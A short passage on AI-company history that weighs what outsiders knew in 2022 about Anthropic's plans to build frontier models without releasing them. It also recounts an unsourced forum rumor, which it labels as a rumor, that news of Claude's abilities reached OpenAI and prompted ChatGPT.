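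Whether there was a promise matters a great deal for how far to trust Anthropic now, but much less for what outsiders knew in 2022. Both sides agree that Anthropic meant to build models near the frontier and was in no hurry to release them. Amodei had publicly stated the aim of building such models in his March 2022 interview. In October, Gwern learned about the release plan in more definite form. Under that plan, the lack of a product was to be expected, so it was no sign that Anthropic lacked a good model.

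Gwern did not claim to have heard about a finished chatbot, and Anthropic could have had a plan without having carried it out. In one of the forum discussions, however, a participant suggested that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The participant gave this only about a 30% chance and cited no source, so it is a rumor. If it were true, Anthropic would have kept Claude secret from the public but not from OpenAI, the competitor it was most anxious not to provoke.
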